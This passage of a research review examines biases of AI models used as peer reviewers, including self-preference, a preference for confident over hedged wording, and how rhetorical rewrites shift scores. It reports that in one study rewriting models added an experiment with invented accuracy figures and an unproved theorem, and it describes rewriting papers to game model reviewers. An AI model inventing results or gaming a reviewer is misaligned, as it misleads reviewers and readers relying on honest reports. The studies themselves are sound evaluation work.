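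Kim and colleagues then had models make the same judgements. On whether a criticism was correct, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts 87.9% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 85.8% of the time. Most of the criticisms were correct, however, so a judge that approved everything would also agree with the experts most of the time. A judge could have high overall agreement and still be too lenient towards one model family's reviews.

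The table compares the experts' ratings with those of the automatic judge in a benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from almost the same papers. It shows the share of criticisms that met all three standards.

| Reviewer | Experts | Automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The experts put GPT-5.2 about 10 points ahead of Gemini, while the automatic judge put it about 36 points ahead. The judge may prefer the way GPT-5.2 writes criticisms, or it may apply the standards differently from the experts. To find out, researchers would need judges from several model families to grade the same reviews.

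A model could also grade another model's review higher because the two share opinions. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper, about 21% of pairs from two models made the same point, compared with about 3% of pairs from two people. So a model grading another model's review will often find criticisms it would have made itself.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning so that assessing reviews would depend less on opinion. A Claude, a GPT and a Gemini model then decided by majority whether each review had found the errors. A review written by a model from one of these families therefore had one judge from the same family and two from other families.

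Of the 4,084 verdicts, 93.5% were unanimous, and a biased judge from the writer's model family couldn't have changed those if the other judges were unbiased. A single Claude judge re-examined the uncertain cases and reversed 2.7% of all verdicts. Even if favouritism by one family decided every split verdict and every reversal, that would be fewer than one verdict in ten.

The reviewers differed by much more than that. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. All three judges could still share a bias, but deciding whether a review mentions a particular error depends little on taste.

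The benchmark also happens to provide a rough test of whether reviewers overlook errors by their own family. A Claude model wrote the errors in the astrophysics papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote those in the machine-learning papers. With a detailed prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 found 53.3% of the errors in astrophysics and 72.2% in machine learning. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 37.3% and 51.1%. If each reviewer has the same blind spot for its family's errors, and the change of field affects both equally, its size is

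$$\text{blind spot} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(72.2-53.3)-(51.1-37.3)\right] \approx 2.6 \text{ points}$$

Each of the four detection rates has a margin of error of about 6 to 9 points, so this is not clear evidence of a blind spot. The errors were small edits to papers by other authors. A reviewer might miss more errors when a model from its own family wrote the whole argument around them. Zubeldia and colleagues could test this by planting the same errors in papers by different models.

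## Which features of the writing change a model reviewer's score?

In simulated reviews by Li, Gu and colleagues, human papers scored higher after a model polished them, but polishing changes many features of a text at once. Three larger studies from 2026 also had models rewrite conference papers, and two of them changed one feature at a time. Model reviewers responded most to how boldly a paper states its claims and how much it emphasises its evidence, and hardly at all to its vocabulary and sentence structure.

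### Confident and hedged versions of the same paper

*Style over Substance?* used 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half of which had been accepted. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in four ways: with more confidence, with more hedging, in English typical of native speakers, and in English typical of fluent non-native speakers. It had to keep the grammar correct and the length about the same. Six models then reviewed every version separately. The table shows how often each version scored higher than its counterpart. The remaining pairs were ties.

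| Reviewer | Confident | Hedged | Native-like | Non-native-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 17% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 19% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 33% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 24% | 19% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 19% | 17% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 37% | 34% |

The confident version won 1.3 to 7 times as often as the hedged one, depending on the reviewer. The type of English made no significant difference to any reviewer's overall score.

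Authorship alone can't explain the preference for confidence, because Claude Opus 5 wrote both versions. An own-model premium, a family premium or a shared preference for model text should raise both scores equally. The preference was also strong in reviewers from several companies. It was strongest in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nearly as strong in Google's Gemma 3.

The average difference in score was modest, from about 0.1 points for GPT-5.5 to 0.8 for GLM 4.7 on a ten-point scale, but it could still change decisions. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hedged version. Sonnet's average score was close to that threshold, so a small shift moved many papers across it. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL scored nearly everything well above the threshold and almost never changed their decisions.

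The reviewers also scored soundness, significance, evidence and clarity separately. All six gave the confident versions higher marks for the first three, although the methods and results were the same. Native-like English mainly affected clarity, which four of the six reviewers scored slightly higher. These reviewers apparently detected the difference in language without changing their overall score. When the researchers told reviewers to give substantial weight to style, GPT-5.5 preferred the native-like version 6.8 times as often as the other version.

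### Is it confidence or the lack of hedging?

The hedged versions differed far more from the originals than the confident ones did. Hedges, such as "may" or "suggests", appeared 1.5 times per 1,000 words in the originals, 0.8 times in the confident versions and 13.6 times in the hedged versions. Words that express certainty, called *boosters*, rose only from 1.9 to 3.2 per 1,000 words in the confident versions. The comparison therefore mostly measures the effect of adding a lot of hedging to papers that had little.

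The researchers tried to separate the two by inserting or deleting such words with simple rules. Three models reviewed the results:

| Change | GPT-5.5: higher / lower score | Claude Sonnet 4.6: higher / lower | Gemini 3.5 Flash: higher / lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges added to the confident version | 7% / 23% | 6% / 39% | 26% / 40% |
| Boosters removed from the confident version | 14% / 15% | 14% / 23% | 28% / 31% |
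| Boosters added to the hedged version | 7% / 21% | 12% / 23% | 22% / 37% |

Adding hedges lowered scores, and adding boosters to the hedged version lowered them further, so a simple preference for confidence can't explain both drops. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the two drops were about equal, even though the rules added three times as many hedges as boosters.

Boosters may do harm because they clash with the hedges around them, as in "this may clearly show", or because inserting words by rule makes sentences clumsy. Clumsiness could also explain some of the harm done by the added hedges. It is less likely to explain the main result, because there Claude Opus 5 rewrote whole sections and could fit the hedges into its sentences.

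### Does hedging change the claim?

If hedging changes what a paper claims, some of the penalty is deserved.

The rewriting was supposed to change only how firmly a paper stated its claims. The researchers checked this with AlignScore, a program that measures how factually consistent two texts are, with a maximum score of 1. Compared with the originals, the confident versions scored 0.965 and the hedged versions scored 0.895. Deleting the hedges and boosters before the comparison raised the hedged versions' score only to 0.935, so these words explain only part of the difference.

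The sample passages also suggest that hedging changes the meaning somewhat. In one, the authors evaluate two properties of their texts in the original but "attempt to assess" them in the hedged version, so a reader could reasonably wonder whether they succeeded. In another, a framework that preserves a paper's content becomes one "seeking to preserve" it.

A reviewer might also take hedging as a hint of problems the authors haven't described, since scientists usually know more about a study's weak points than they can fit into a paper. This could be a useful clue in real papers, but it was misleading in the experiment because Claude added the hedging without knowing anything about the research beyond the text.

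These arguments could justify a small penalty, but they don't justify the higher marks for evidence when both versions reported the same numbers. Preference training plausibly explains the rest of the score difference, since reward models also give lower scores to correct answers that are hedged.

### Could predictability explain the preference?

The familiarity account could explain the result if the hedged versions were less predictable to the reviewers. *Style over Substance?* reports no perplexities, so readers can't check this from the published results. Gemma 3, Qwen3 VL and GLM 4.7 are openly available, so the researchers could calculate how predictable each version was to those three reviewers.

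A rough calculation suggests that the difference in average perplexity is small. The hedged versions had about 13 more hedges per 1,000 words than the confident ones. Suppose each hedge is one token and its negative log-probability is 5 higher than average, which would make it very surprising. The average for the whole paper would then rise by

$$\frac{13 \times 5}{1{,}000} = 0.065$$

This increases the perplexity by about 7%, whereas in Awuni and colleagues' panel, text from other model families had about twice the perplexity of text from the judge's own family. The rewriting also changed other words, so the true difference could be larger. A reviewer might also respond more to a few surprising phrases than to the average perplexity.

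The amount of rewording doesn't explain the preference either. Claude left 80% of the sentences unchanged in the confident versions and 72% in the hedged ones, compared with 57% in the native-like versions and 67% in the non-native-like ones. Yet the native-like and non-native-like versions received almost the same overall scores.

This would be strong evidence against the familiarity explanation if the two kinds of English differed in perplexity, but they may not. The native-like versions used more varied words, which tends to raise perplexity, and more stock academic phrases, which tends to lower it.

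### Which kinds of rhetoric matter?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, tested a wider range of features. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 ICLR 2026 submissions that covered the full range of human ratings. For each of six features, each model wrote one version of the paper that strengthened the feature and one that weakened it. Further rewrites that combined features brought the total to 4,200 manuscripts. Five models reviewed them under both standard and strict instructions.

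The table shows the average change from the original's score on a ten-point scale, across both rewriters, all five reviewers and both sets of instructions.

| Feature | Strengthened | Weakened | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the reported evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Boldness of claims and novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the stated scope | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
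| Formality of technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

The three features with large effects all concern what the paper claims or how well it seems to support those claims. For boldness and scope, caution lowered scores more than assertiveness raised them, which fits the strong effect of hedging in the other experiment. Complex vocabulary and syntax had almost no effect, and neither did native-like English.

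So in these two experiments, fluency bias was mostly a preference for confident wording. But every version was competently written, so the experiments didn't test how reviewers would score bad grammar or clumsy prose.

The rewrites also changed more than tone. Li, Wang and colleagues asked the models to preserve the methods, results and meaning, but let them revise captions, tables and the discussion of results. Automatic checks covered only items such as citations, labels and code. A model might have emphasised evidence by pointing out a comparison that the original paper had left in a table, which would help any reader, or narrowed the scope by claiming less. Some of the gap could be a fair response to such changes.

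Papers that first scored 1 to 3 gained an average of 1.05 points when a model emphasised their evidence, while those that first scored 8 to 10 lost 0.19. Part of each change would happen by chance without any rewriting. Comparing the strengthened and weakened versions with each other is more reliable than comparing either with the original, since both start from the same paper.

Strict instructions increased the effect of emphasising evidence on reviewers' scores. These instructions required concrete evidence for high ratings and told reviewers not to reward presentation unless it affected the scientific assessment. They lowered the average score by 1.36 points, but widened the gap between emphasised and played-down evidence from 0.46 points under the standard instructions to 0.72. A reviewer that looks harder for evidence may respond more to how prominently the paper displays it.

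### Do reviewers prefer rewrites by related models?

Li, Wang and colleagues don't report a test of family preference, but their design allows a rough one. GPT-5.5 was both a rewriter and a reviewer, and Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed rewrites by Opus 4.8, which is from the same family. The table shows the average change in score under the standard instructions. The first two columns average all twelve single-feature versions. The last two cover versions in which a model strengthened all six features at once.

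| Reviewer | One feature, by GPT-5.5 | One feature, by Opus 4.8 | All six, by GPT-5.5 | All six, by Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −0.01 | −0.02 | +0.06 | +0.23 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.46 |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.12 | +0.47 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.05 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.28 | −0.17 | −0.14 | +0.19 |

GPT-5.5 didn't prefer its own rewrites to Opus's. Sonnet 5 did prefer Opus's to GPT-5.5's, but this could simply mean that Opus was the better rewriter. Comparing the two reviewers' preferences cancels that difference. For the single-feature versions, the estimated premium for a reviewer's own family is

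$$\text{premium} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.05-0.08)-(-0.28+0.17)\right] = 0.04$$

points. The same calculation gives about 0.11 for the versions with all six features, and 0.03 for those versions under the strict instructions. These are small effects, and they combine GPT-5.5's preference for its own text with Sonnet's preference for a sibling's.

The other reviewers' scores add little support for a family premium. On the versions with all six features, GPT-5 mini favoured Opus's rewrites over those of GPT-5.5, a model from its own family, by 0.35 points, slightly more than Sonnet did. GPT-5.5 favoured Opus's rewrites least, by 0.10 points. That could reflect a premium for its own rewrites, but its scores also changed less than most reviewers' whichever model did the rewriting.

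The single-feature columns also provide evidence about the shared preference for model text. They include equal numbers of strengthened and weakened versions, so the intended changes partly cancel and leave the general effect of having a model rewrite the paper. That effect was +0.003 points across all five reviewers, so model wording alone seems to have brought no advantage here. But the penalties for caution may have hidden a small gain, and some of the original papers probably already contained model-written prose.

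*Style over Substance?* offers a similar clue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the originals an average score of 4.68 and Claude Opus 5's confident versions an average of 4.58. If Sonnet strongly favored text from its own model family, the confident versions should have scored higher. But the rewriting also removed all mentions of appendices, and this may have lowered the scores. Reviewers never saw the appendices in any version, but they may give a paper credit for details it says are there.

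### Rewriting a paper to raise its score

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, tested how easily a rewrite could raise a paper's score. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 rewrote 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, and GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed each paper before and after the rewrite. The two rewriters, three reviewers and four versions of the instructions made 24 combinations. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale.

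The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which Baumann and colleagues consider consistent with self-preference. But both rewriters were GPT models, so this result can't distinguish self-preference from a stronger response to rewriting in general. Distinguishing the two would require rewrites by a Claude model.

In the same study, GPT-5.4's rewrites raised scores more than GPT-5.1's did with every reviewer, including GPT-5.1. This is evidence against reviewers' preference for their own text as the main cause. If GPT-5.1 did favor its own text, the effect was too small to outweigh GPT-5.4's greater skill at raising scores.

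The 0.45-point increase also doesn't measure the effect of wording alone, because the rewriting models were given the reviewer's earlier criticisms and were allowed to add missing material. Baumann and colleagues inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least one point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained an experiment with invented accuracy figures and another a theorem with no proof in the original. These additions may have raised the scores, which would be a failure to detect fabrication rather than a preference for the style.

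Responding to criticism may have contributed little to the gain. When Li, Wang and colleagues gave their rewriters a review to work from, scores were slightly lower on average than after a second rewrite without a review. But the rewriters were not allowed to change the research, which limited how they could answer objections.

The rewritten papers in Baumann and colleagues' study contained more hedging and more emphasis. On average, rewriting added 52 hedging words to a paper and removed 29, yet scores rose. In a 7,000-word paper, the net gain of 23 would be about three per 1,000 words, far fewer than in the heavily hedged versions in *Style over Substance?*. A few hedges may do no harm or even help, by answering a complaint that the paper overclaims.

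Two other studies give weaker evidence about causes. According to *Style over Substance?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) found that in many fields, ChatGPT's scores for research were more closely linked to a text's length and complexity than experts' scores were. But they compared different papers, and papers with more complex text may also differ in the research itself. The controlled rewrites showed almost no effect of complexity, which suggests that such differences explain at least part of the link. According to Li, Wang and colleagues, Kaneko (2026) searched for paraphrases of abstracts that raised a model's score. Such a search can show that wording matters, but not which feature of the wording is responsible.

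### Do model reviewers agree with each other more than with people?

If model reviewers share a taste that people lack, models should agree with each other more than with people. Baumann and colleagues found this pattern in the scores for their 60 papers:

| Pair of reviewers | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.1 and a person | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a person | 0.12 |
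| Either model and a person | 0.15 |
| Two people | 0.14 |

But the two models agreed with human reviewers about as well as human reviewers agreed with one another. Across all ICLR 2026 papers, the correlation between two human reviewers was only 0.18. Individual human scores vary so much that nothing could correlate strongly with them, so the models' low correlation of 0.15 with human scores doesn't by itself show that models judge papers differently.

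A standard correction for noise gives a better comparison. Suppose each model's score combines a view that the models share with some random error, and each person's score combines a view that people share with some random error. The correlation between the two shared views is then roughly

$$\frac{0.15}{\sqrt{0.49 \times 0.14}} \approx 0.57$$

If models and people scored papers on the same qualities and differed only in how noisy their scores were, this figure would be close to 1. A value of 0.57 suggests that the models share some preferences or blind spots that people don't have. But the estimate comes from only 60 papers and is very uncertain, so the true value could still be near 1.

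Li, Wang and colleagues found closer agreement when they compared models with the average of several human reviews, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Averaging removes some of the noise in human scores. They also deliberately included very weak and very strong papers in their sample, which makes agreement easier.

Models' written comments also resemble one another more than people's do. Baumann and colleagues used a program to compare the weaknesses and questions that different reviewers raised about the same paper. Average similarity was 0.84 for models and 0.66 for people, where 1 means identical. All the model reviewers had the same instructions, which probably explains some of the similarity. The program also can't fully distinguish similar wording from similar criticism.

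A model reviewer can agree closely with people and still be influenced by style. Of the three reviewers that *Style over Substance?* compared with people, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave scores closest to the human average, closer than a typical human reviewer's. It also had the strongest preference for confident wording of the six models tested.

### How do human reviewers respond to style?

Human reviewers also respond to how a paper is written, although the studies cited in *Style over Substance?* mostly concern language proficiency. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2020) showed reviewers abstracts with the same scientific content in different English, and found preliminary evidence that reviewers rated the non-native-like versions lower. Saposnik and colleagues (2014) found that papers from non-English-speaking countries received lower scores and fewer acceptances at the journal *Stroke*, even after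 adjusting for other differences. In a simulated review, Sayegh and colleagues (2024) found a modest link between writing style and recommendations to publish.

None of the six models significantly favoured native-like English in its overall scores, so model reviewers may be fairer than people to researchers who write in a second language. The comparison is indirect, because the human experiment used only abstracts and the models read versions that Claude had kept free of errors. The *Stroke* result could also reflect attitudes to an author's country, which a model would have less chance to apply to an anonymous paper.

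There is less direct evidence on how people respond to confidence. Li, Wang and colleagues cite work by James and colleagues (2024) that links certain wording to how rigorous a paper seems, so human reviewers may also reward confident wording. None of the three rewriting studies had people score the versions, so their results show that wording affects model reviewers, but not that it affects them more than it affects people. A study could answer that question by asking human reviewers to score the confident and hedged versions of the same papers, with each person seeing only one version of a paper.
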